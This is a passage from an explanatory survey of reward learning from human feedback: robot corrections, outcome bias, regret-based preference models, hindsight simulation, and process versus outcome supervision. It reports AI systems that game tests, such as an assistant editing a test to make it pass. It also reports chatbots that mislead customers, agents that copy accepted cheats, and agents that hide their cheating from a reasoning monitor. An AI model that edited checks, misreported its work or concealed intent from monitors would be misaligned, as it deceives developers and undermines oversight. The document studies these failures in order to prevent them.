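| Before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| After updating every feature | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| After updating only the feature that changed most | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three pushes like this would reduce the weight on uprightness to 0.05 under the first rule. The person would then have to reteach the robot that uprightness matters.

Losey and colleagues call the second rule *one-at-a-time* learning. It assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature, though the person can correct a different one a moment later. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight alone would alter its best path, and pick the weight whose effect best matched the push. That takes too long during a movement, so the robot instead puts all the features on a common scale and picks the one the push changed most.

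In simulation, the two rules gave identical results when the simulated person made perfect corrections. Another simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

The evidence from real people is more mixed. Twelve participants taught a robot arm in two tasks, after the researchers had told them how each learning rule worked. In one task, where the robot held the cup at the wrong angle and carried it too high, one-at-a-time learning ended with more accurate weights. In the other, where only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle better but was worse at learning the right height.

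This may be because some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The robot would then have updated the weight on the angle and ignored what those pushes showed about height. Both weights would get fewer updates, which would help the one that was already right but hurt the one that needed to change.

Across both tasks, one-at-a-time learning moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they didn't spend significantly less time on corrections or use significantly less force.

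The rule can also fail when people do exactly what they intend. Someone who lowers and straightens a cup in one movement makes two corrections, but the robot discards the smaller one. Losey and colleagues tested only two or three features, all easy for people to understand. With dozens of features, an accidental change is more likely to be the largest.

### When no known feature explains the push

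One-at-a-time learning always attributes a correction to some feature, even if the robot has no feature for what the person was correcting. Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's distance to the table but not for its angle. If someone twists the gripper to stop coffee from spilling, and the cup happens to move down by a centimetre, the robot wrongly learns that people prefer cups near tables.

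In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot check how well its known features explain a push before learning from it. They assume that people don't waste effort. Someone who wanted the robot to hold a cup lower would push roughly straight down, so a strong sideways push that lowers the cup only slightly was probably about something else.

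To measure this, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

confidence = k / [2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the actual push, ‖u*‖ is the strength of the gentlest equivalent push, *k* is the number of separate forces in a push (one per joint), and λ is how much the model assumes people dislike effort. If a push of strength 2 would have been enough and the person used 2.5, the difference in the brackets is 2.25. If they used 10, the difference is 96, and confidence is about 43 times lower.

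Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people whose aims they knew, and used them to turn confidence into a probability *p* that a known feature explains the push. The update becomes:

w ← w + α · p · [f(τ_wanted) − f(τ_planned)]

The robot makes the ordinary update when *p* is 1 and leaves its weights unchanged when *p* is 0. People often change several features by accident, so the robot calculates confidence separately for each feature.

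In the recorded data, people's pushes noticeably changed the robot's known features even when they were correcting something it had no feature for, so the robot would have wrongly learned from those pushes under the ordinary update. Confidence was significantly higher for pushes that known features did explain.

In a second study, 12 participants corrected a robot in four tasks. In two, the robot had the relevant feature, and the new method did about as well as the ordinary update. In the other two, the feature was missing, and the robot's final behaviour was closer to what participants were trying to teach under the new method. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The new method helped by keeping the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction. It couldn't supply the missing feature, and a robot with no feature for a cup's angle can't learn to keep the cup upright.

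The method has a more serious weakness when a known feature happens to fit the person's movement. Bobu and colleagues tested a related version on full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm through the whole movement. They asked participants to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, and from one of those paths it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

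Other participants' demonstrations avoided their bodies but passed near the laptop. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence dropped again. Varied feedback can therefore expose the mistake, but a single user who always sits in the same place may not provide that variety.

Confidence can be low even when the robot has the right feature. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best possible path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single natural demonstration looked like a poor attempt to keep it close to the table. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot did identify the right feature.

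The right response to low confidence depends on the robot's job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask, while one working alone with occasional corrections could ignore those it can't explain.

### Corrections that make sense only together

Some physical corrections look wrong until the person makes the next one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person could push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm towards the correct side squeezed or stretched the bag, and moving the second arm restored its shape.

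A robot that treats each push separately will read the first one as a sign that the bag's shape doesn't matter. If the robot instead waits for the final path, it can't learn during the task, and the path still includes the stretch where the bag was out of shape.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence under each set of weights the person might have. The score adds up the reward of the path after every push, giving more weight to later pushes, and subtracts the total effort. The robot then compares it with the best score that anyone could have achieved:

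P(pushes | w) ∝ exp[score(w) − best possible score(w)]

Comparing the pushes with the best possible score keeps the system from wrongly concluding that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape. Even someone who cares about it can't redirect both arms without distorting the bag a little, so the first push counts only slightly against that preference, and the second push supports it.

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct inferences |
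|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| From the final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

These results come from nine people who each corrected the robots five times. The robots had only three sets of weights to choose from, so interpreting each push separately did no better than guessing. In an online experiment with a single simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, presumably because people could fix everything by the end. The sequence was more informative when people had to correct two robots in turn.

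Learning about one feature at a time would not solve the grocery-bag problem. If the first push distorted the bag more than it moved the bag towards the goal, the robot would learn only the wrong lesson. This method guards against accidental changes, but the person here knowingly accepted the change and planned to reverse it.

### Using words to interpret a push

A driver who nudges the wheel away from a traffic cone may also steer closer to a puddle. The movement alone doesn't show whether the driver cares about cones, likes puddles or wanted another lane. Saying "stay away from the cones" removes most of the ambiguity but doesn't specify how far away to stay.

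Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two signals. One call to a language model marks which features the remark is about. A second call estimates how much each weight should change and how certain that estimate is. Both calls also receive a description of the scene and of how the push changed the features. The update for each weight is then:

change in w = [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] · Δf + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] · μ

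Here Δf is how much the push changed the feature, μ is the language model's suggested change in weight, and σ² is the model's uncertainty about that change. Λ is the robot's resistance to changing the weight, which is large for features the remark isn't about.

Suppose the nudge increases the distance from the cone by 0.5 and reduces the distance from the puddle by 0.3. Let Λ be 1 for features the remark is about and 100 for the rest, and let σ² be 0.1 for a clear remark and 10 for a vague one. For the clear remark, the language model outputs a suggested increase of 1 in the weight on distance from cones. For the vague one, it outputs a suggested increase of 0.2 in each of the weights on distance from cones and distance from puddles.

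| Feedback | Change in weight on distance from cones | Change in weight on distance from puddles |
|---|---|---|
| The push alone | +0.50 | −0.30 |
| The push and "be careful" | +0.47 | −0.25 |
| The push and "stay away from the cones" | +0.95 | −0.003 |

With the clear remark, the car correctly learns almost nothing about puddles, but with the vague one, it mostly follows the push and keeps most of the error.

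In a driving simulator with one cone and one puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 from pushes alone and 0.08 with the full method, although results varied considerably with the wording. A version that used the remark only to select features, and took the size of each change from the push, had an error of 0.30. On a simulated robot arm, selecting features barely helped, with an error of 0.100 against 0.102 for pushes alone and 0.044 for the full method. Most of the full method's benefit on the arm came from the language model's estimate of how much to change each weight.

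A version that left the push out of the update did about as well as the full method in simulation. It still got some information from the push, because the language model's input showed how the push had changed the features. The simulated remarks also matched the features closely, which real remarks often don't.

That difference showed up when 15 people without special training taught the car using a steering wheel and a microphone. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any one of the car's features. The full method now had significantly lower error than pushes alone or the version without the push in its update. Participants preferred it to both and found it easier to understand than learning from pushes alone. They didn't find it significantly easier to use.

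The method depends on the language model being uncertain when it should be. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's suggested changes are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful. If the model confidently took "the obstacle" to mean the puddle, that reading would override the push in the formula, and the car would make the same mistake whenever someone used the phrase. Processing each correction also took about three to six seconds, so the car might be well past the cone before it learned anything. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring this below a second.

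QuickLAP still needs a list of features from its designers, so it can't learn to keep a cup upright if nobody included the cup's angle. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits the list. A language model uses people's spoken or written corrections to add missing features, broaden features that are too specific, and hide irrelevant ones. The robot then uses the edited list to learn its weights from demonstrations.

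In the coffee example, "you're going to spill it" could lead FLEX to add the angle of the cup before the robot interprets anyone's movements. A person who then guided the arm while keeping the cup level would give the robot evidence about the right feature. Hiding features could also prevent some accidental credit, since a robot that ignores the laptop can't conclude that someone was protecting it. But if the language model hides a feature the person cares about, later demonstrations can't restore its weight until another correction brings the feature back.

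## Separating approval of a result from approval of the method

The developer who wrote "Great, it works now" approved of the result, but training on that praise also rewards the model for editing the test to get that result.

Treating approval of a result as approval of the method is often harmless, since good methods tend to produce good results. It causes trouble when a poor method produces a result that looks good, either by luck or by tampering with whatever the person checks.

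### How results affect people's judgement of decisions

The result of a decision influences how people rate it, even when they are asked to judge only the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both times.

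Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The students rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so many of them were probably judging as they meant to. But the 44 who said it shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

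Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A developer who hasn't read the code is in this position. Passing tests are normally a good sign that the repair was sound, but not if the assistant can make them pass without repairing anything.

With enough data, luck distorts scores only to a limited extent. In the replication, the physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. If 92% of operations succeed, the average over many patients approaches about 1.70, which reflects the true odds. Rare disasters are harder to learn from, because a method that fails badly once in a hundred uses has about a 90% chance of getting through ten uses without failing, and until it fails it gets the same praise as a safe method.

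### Two models of what a comparison expresses

In RLHF, people often compare two short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, and the learner has to assume what their choices depend on. The usual assumption is *partial return*, the total reward collected within a segment σ:

partial return(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

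regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(s) is the total reward someone could expect from situation *s* by making the best decisions from then on. Q*(s, a) is the total they could expect by taking action *a* first and making the best decisions afterwards. Both models turn the gap between two segments into a probability with the same formula reward models use for pairs of answers.

Under partial return, the gap is partial return(σ₁) − partial return(σ₂). Under regret, it is regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁), because less regret is better.

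Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. When nothing is random, a segment's regret is the best possible total from its start, minus the sum of the reward collected and the best possible total from its end. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other a regret of 0. This could happen if two vans start five steps from the goal and one drives away from it while the other drives toward it.

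| | Van drives towards the goal | Van drives away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward collected in the segment | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Partial return predicts that people will prefer the first van 50% of the time, while regret predicts 98%.

The models also differ in how they handle luck. In another example from the same paper, an agent can choose a safe option that scores 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. A loss subtracts 10 points.

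| | A win pays 11 | A win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the gamble | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ranking by partial return | Winning, playing safe, losing | Winning, playing safe, losing |
| Ranking by regret | Gambling, whether it won or lost, then playing safe | Playing safe, then gambling, whether it won or lost |

Someone who always prefers the better result gives the same answers in both columns, so a learner can't tell from those answers whether the gamble is worth taking. (If people sometimes choose the worse result, and do so more often when the results are close, the frequencies contain some of the missing information.)

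Regret seems closer to what a developer would want to express about the edited test, but the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. A developer who compares two sessions by reading only their positive final reports will have no reason to prefer an honest repair to an edited test.

### Which model fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains or loses a point or two for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. They taught participants these values, let them drive the van, and then asked them to compare pairs of short segments of driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

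Each model's score is its prediction error, where lower is better and pure guessing scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means the typical probability they gave to people's actual choices was about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

The regret and partial return models both learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving when training sets were large, but the regret model did so more often when they were small. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch it produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

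But nothing in the game was random, so a good decision always led to a good position. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that in such games regret makes the same predictions as a third model, *change in expected return*, which counts the reward collected plus any improvement in the agent's prospects, including improvements due to luck. The delivery data are good evidence that people look beyond the reward collected inside a segment. They can't show whether people would approve of a sensible gamble that lost, and the surgery ratings suggest that many wouldn't.

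### What a learner gets when it treats regret as reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what these systems learn if people actually choose by regret. The result is an estimate of the *optimal advantage*:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

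The optimal advantage, A*, compares an action with the best one available, whereas the advantage used in COACH compares it with the learner's current policy. The sum of A* over a segment is the segment's regret with the sign reversed. The fitting procedure estimates numbers whose sums explain people's choices, so it produces A*, which is then treated as if it were reward.

If the estimate is exact, this mistake does no harm. The best action in every situation has an optimal advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. A learner that treats these numbers as rewards can't get a total above 0, and it reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time, so the best policies stay the same. Learning can also be faster, because each number already accounts for the action's long-term consequences.

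When estimating scores for actions, it is especially easy to get them all wrong by the same amount. If segments have the same length, adding a constant to every action's score doesn't change the difference between any two segments, so the comparisons can't determine the right constant. Suppose a coding assistant has finished a repair and can either stop or run the tests again for no reason, and the learned scores are all 0.5 too high.

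| Action | Exact optimal advantage | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 |
| Run the tests again | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Stopping still has the higher score, so an assistant that picks the highest-scoring action will stop. But one that adds up the scores as reward gains 0.3 for every unnecessary run and never has a reason to finish. Fido kept pacing outside the house because of the same kind of loop, except that here nobody praised the wrong action. If the scores are too low instead, each loop lowers the total reward, and the learner may end a task too early.

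Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, with a program choosing between segments by regret. Picking the highest score and adding up the scores performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy would end the task.

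Including segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. These segments gave the fitting procedure a fixed reference point and moved the best score in each situation closer to 0.

Standard RLHF for chatbots largely avoids the problem because it scores each reply as a separate decision, which is a sensible way to use an advantage. If a developer added up the same scores over a long conversation, the loops could come back.

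### Getting people to answer the question the algorithm assumes

Designers can try to change what people judge instead of fitting the algorithm to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this with the delivery game. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of these figures, or changed only the wording of the question.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage judgements by partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage judgements by regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

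| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be statistically significant |

Showing people the figures is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching is more practical but tires people. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more difficulty concentrating than those who learned partial return. People's choices were already fairly close to regret without any intervention, so there was less room for improvement.

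A dataset that better fits the assumed model of how people choose doesn't always produce a better reward. When people were taught to judge by partial return, their choices matched that model more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving than rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. Teaching people to judge by regret did improve the learned rewards.

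In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, asking about decision-making had no significant effect on people's choices. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage people to judge paths by change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards judging by regret. Designers would therefore need to test a new question before relying on it.

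Asking a developer how well the assistant solved a coding problem at least prompts them to judge the right thing. The developer still needs to see the changes, and reading them takes longer than checking that the tests passed.

### Judging after seeing the consequences

People sometimes judge a result before they know what it is. Someone may be delighted with confident shopping advice until the product arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that helped customers choose between three products. The chatbots could see each product's features, but customers had to ask about them.

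In ordinary RLHF, evaluators rate the advice immediately, so their ratings depend on their expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, which the evaluator sees before giving feedback. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys and the product's real features, so a false claim can influence the purchase without improving the product.

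Liang and colleagues scored the true benefit to customers from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's. When they trained a model on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below 0. In one example, the model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when none did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and true benefit rose.

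The feedback for training came from a language model that played the customer, but the researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

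Anyone who looked only at the first row would have chosen the chatbot that misled its customers. The difference also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44. After training on the shopping task, it averaged 0.43 with immediate feedback and 0.50 with hindsight feedback.

In tasks where luck matters, hindsight could encourage the bias that Baron and Hershey found, because it makes the outcome more prominent. A simulator can produce many outcomes, though, so that good and bad luck balance out. The bias was less of a concern in the shopping task, where the outcome mainly showed whether the chatbot had told the truth.

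For the tax function, hindsight could mean showing the developer a simulated bill that is a cent short, which would probably end their enthusiasm. A simulation that stopped at the passing tests would not change their opinion. Designers therefore have to know which consequences to simulate, and Liang and colleagues expect this to be harder for tasks with many stages.

### How other agents interpret an accepted result

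Accepting a result can also spread the bad method behind it to other AI agents without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass, and told them not to write code just to satisfy that test. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

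With the code unchanged, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied, probably because the teammate's code also showed them how to pass the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The models' weights stayed fixed and the labels came from an automatic check, so the experiments are evidence about how agents interpret acceptance. They don't show how human trainers give feedback or what a reward model learns from it. They do suggest that agents can take a record of accepted work as approval of methods that nobody has examined.

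### Feedback on final answers and on steps

A more direct way to separate the method from the result is to give feedback on the method. For language models, this usually means judging each step of a solution. *Outcome supervision* judges only the final answer, while *process supervision* judges the steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the corresponding reward models:

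outcome: p = ORM(question, whole solution)

process: pₜ = PRM(question and steps before t, step t)

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, while a process reward model estimates the probability that step *t* is correct. Cursor's feedback at the exact point of a failed tool call loosely resembles process supervision.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) describes early experiments on school mathematics. Feedback on final answers was enough to get few wrong answers, and it needed fewer labels than feedback on the steps. Getting few errors in the reasoning required feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it. The paper recommends outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check is available, and process feedback otherwise. The developer's test suite was neither reliable nor complete,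 because the assistant could edit it.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. A larger reward model labelled each step for the first kind and each whole solution for the second. The third kind came from checking the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward models at every amount of data, and the larger model's labels for whole solutions worked better than those from checking final answers.

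Checking answers has the same weakness as the developer's praise, since it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues note that their problem set probably exaggerates this weakness. But step labels also worked better than the larger model's verdicts on whole solutions, which should be less prone to this error. Knowing where a solution went wrong therefore seems to help in itself.

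The main obstacle was the cost of having experts label every step. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that many researchers therefore generate the labels automatically. A common method has a model complete a partial solution several times, then scores the latest step by the share of completions that reach the right answer. The step's score therefore depends on the final result again. Suppose a labelling program applied this method to the assistant's session, with eight completions from each point.

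| Step | Completions that pass the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the line that drops fractions of a cent | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Changes the expected figure in the test | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Labels that show which steps lead to success inherit any mistake in how the program defines success, so the altered test gets the top score. A person who read the steps might notice the problem.

### Why results still need checking

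Judging steps can also mislead, because a step can look right without being right. *VeriGate* (2026) says step-scoring models help with credit assignment, but warns that a policy trained against one can learn to exploit its flaws and score well without reasoning any better. It therefore considers naive use of step scores as the main reward problematic.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence from 2024 that existing step scorers usually didn't generalise to problems harder than those in two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

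Training against a judge can also remove the evidence the judge relies on. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which a monitor detected cheating by reading coding agents' reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that penalising only the final actions can lead to concealment too.

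A check on the final result doesn't depend on how convincing the reasoning looks. If the developer keeps a second set of tests that the assistant can't read or change, altering the visible test no longer helps, and an unusual but sound repair can still get full credit. FACA keeps a check of the final database for a similar reason. Hidden tests can also miss things, so it makes sense to have someone read the changes when a bad method would have serious consequences.

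Developers can also use step scores without training a model to maximise them. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a scorer rates each step of a finished attempt, and the model rewrites the attempt from the lowest-rated step onward. A wrong score can still make the model restart from the wrong step. But because the scores don't change the model's weights, the model doesn't learn to write steps that the scorer overrates.

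## Finding which property of an answer people preferred

Two answers to the same question usually differ in several ways. One may be more accurate, but also longer, friendlier and more neatly laid out. When a rater picks it, the AI system has to infer which of those differences the rater cared about, and the comparisons may not contain enough information to tell.

### Two properties that always appear together

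Reward models turn the gap between two scores into a probability of preference with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−gap). Researchers call this formula the *Bradley–Terry model*, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

Suppose an answer's score depends on only two properties:

r = w_correct · correct + w_warm · warm

Here *correct* and *warm* are 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. In the training data, every pair has one answer that is both correct and warm and one that is neither, and people choose the correct, warm one 88% of the time. The gap between the scores is w_correct + w_warm, so:

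w_correct + w_warm = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these choices equally well, but different pairs lead to very different predictions about whether people would prefer a correct, cold answer or a wrong, warm one.

| Weights (correct, warm) | Chance that correct and warm beats wrong and cold | Chance that correct and cold beats wrong and warm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
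| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

More pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the properties' combined effect, but wouldn't help show how much each property contributed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that reward models have this problem in general, because many different rewards can explain the same preferences, however large the sample.

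The weights the learner ends up with still depend on how it was built. Many training methods penalise large weights, and the smallest pair that adds up to 2 (judged by the sum of squares) is (1, 1). But the split changes if one property is easier to detect. Say warmth registers as 2 in the learner's input and correctness as 1. The smallest weights that fit are then 0.4 for correctness and 0.8 for warmth, so warmth supplies 1.6 of the 2 points. A correct, cold answer would have only a 23% predicted chance of being preferred to a wrong, warm one. Real reward models may well favour warmth in this way, since a few friendly words are easier to recognise than a sound argument.

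A few pairs that separate the two properties can show how much each one counts. When people compare a correct, cold answer with a wrong, warm one, the gap is w_correct − w_warm. If they choose the correct answer 73% of the time, that gap is about 1. Since the weights sum to 2, w_correct is about 1.5 and w_warm is about 0.5.

Even ten such pairs would be enough to tell the rows of the table apart. If people chose the correct answer in nine of them, that result would be about 39 times as probable under (2, 0) as under (1, 1), and nearly nine million times as probable as it would be under (0, 2).

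Ties are useful too. If people judge two correct answers equally good even though only one is warm, the weight on warmth should be about zero. Moya and colleagues (2026) found that training on ties reduces a model's reliance on spurious features overall. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on this finding by picking out the ties that should reduce that reliance most.

Developers can also make separating pairs by rewriting an answer to change one property, but other properties tend to change with it. For example, making a vague answer more precise usually makes it longer, so the rewriting instructions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) specify a more precise version of roughly the same length.

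### Accurate reward models that trained bad robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward model can predict preferences very well and still teach the wrong behaviour. They used simulated robot tasks for which they knew the true reward:

1. They trained an expert robot on the true reward.
2. They made the expert act at random some of the time, from never to always. This gave them 324 trajectories that ranged from excellent to useless.
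3. A program compared every possible pair of trajectories, 52,326 in all, and preferred the one with the higher true reward.
4. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained a new robot to score well on it.

They then tested each reward model on new pairs from the same kind of trajectories and compared the new robots with robots trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
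|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a person's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The new robots had learned to maximise the reward they were trained on, but that reward was wrong. Measured by this learned reward, they scored higher in all three tasks than the robots trained on the true reward, averaging 277 against 124 in the feeding task.

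The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the person's mouth and then on past it, behind their head. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so its distance from the mouth, which should be as small as possible, gave almost the same ranking as its position along a line from front to back. A simplified version shows where the two rankings differ.

| Where the spoon is | Score based on distance | Score based on position |
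|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

Few comparisons covered the last row, so a reward model could learn the position score and still do well on the test. When the robot looked for the highest score, it went to the place where the two measurements differed.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, high reward was slightly correlated with fast-moving joints, and the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. If that weight is 0.01 and speeds usually vary by 10, speed changes the score by only 0.1. But a robot that spins a thousand units faster gains 10 points, which may be more than it could get by reaching the target.

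### Extra features, noisy choices and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then tested what made these errors worse, starting with *distractor features*, which are measurements that the reward model receives but that don't affect the true reward. In the reaching task, these included the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. Removing them all greatly improved the robot's performance, and performance fell almost steadily as more of them were left in.

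Removing irrelevant features didn't help the feeding robot, because its main mistake involved a feature that did matter. The reward model was right to use the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but it had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward.

Noise in the preferences also sharply reduced the robots' performance, even though test accuracy stayed high. One simulated user usually preferred the better trajectory but sometimes chose the worse one, most often when the two were close in quality. This mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse behaviour than others that had less training data and 98.5% accuracy.

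That result makes the evidence about random errors less reassuring. The language reward models still did well on a test of accuracy when a quarter of their labels were random, but in these robot tasks accuracy was a poor predictor of what a policy would learn.

Hidden causes had the largest effect in the feeding task. In a separate comparison, a robot trained with a reward model that received all the relevant information succeeded 97% of the time. (The main experiment's 60% came from a different set-up, so results vary a good deal between set-ups.) When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success dropped to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. So the reward model needed the missing information to work out what the preferences were about,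 though the robot didn't need it to do the task.

Sometimes the reward model had all the information it needed but still couldn't combine it. Scratching requires the robot to touch the right place, move by a minimum amount and not press too hard. The reward model failed to learn this combination even without distractors or noise. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a feature recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion.

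More comparisons helped in some tasks but not others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success in the feeding task rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, while success in the scratching task never exceeded about 1%. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run, and the true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. The larger datasets for that task produced a learned reward that roughly agreed with the true one.

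Two remedies failed. Penalising the robot for straying from the behaviour in the training data made its performance worse. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran 50 rounds of collecting comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour and retraining the reward model. This should have supplied the missing evidence, but the robot still performed poorly. Separating pairs are enough in the two-weight example because the learner has only two numbers to find, but a neural network can fit the new pairs and still learn another mistaken explanation elsewhere.

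All the preferences in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. Real raters are less consistent, which makes the results more worrying in one respect. But the researchers looked for tasks where the problem occurs, so the experiments don't show how common it is.

### Choosing more informative comparisons

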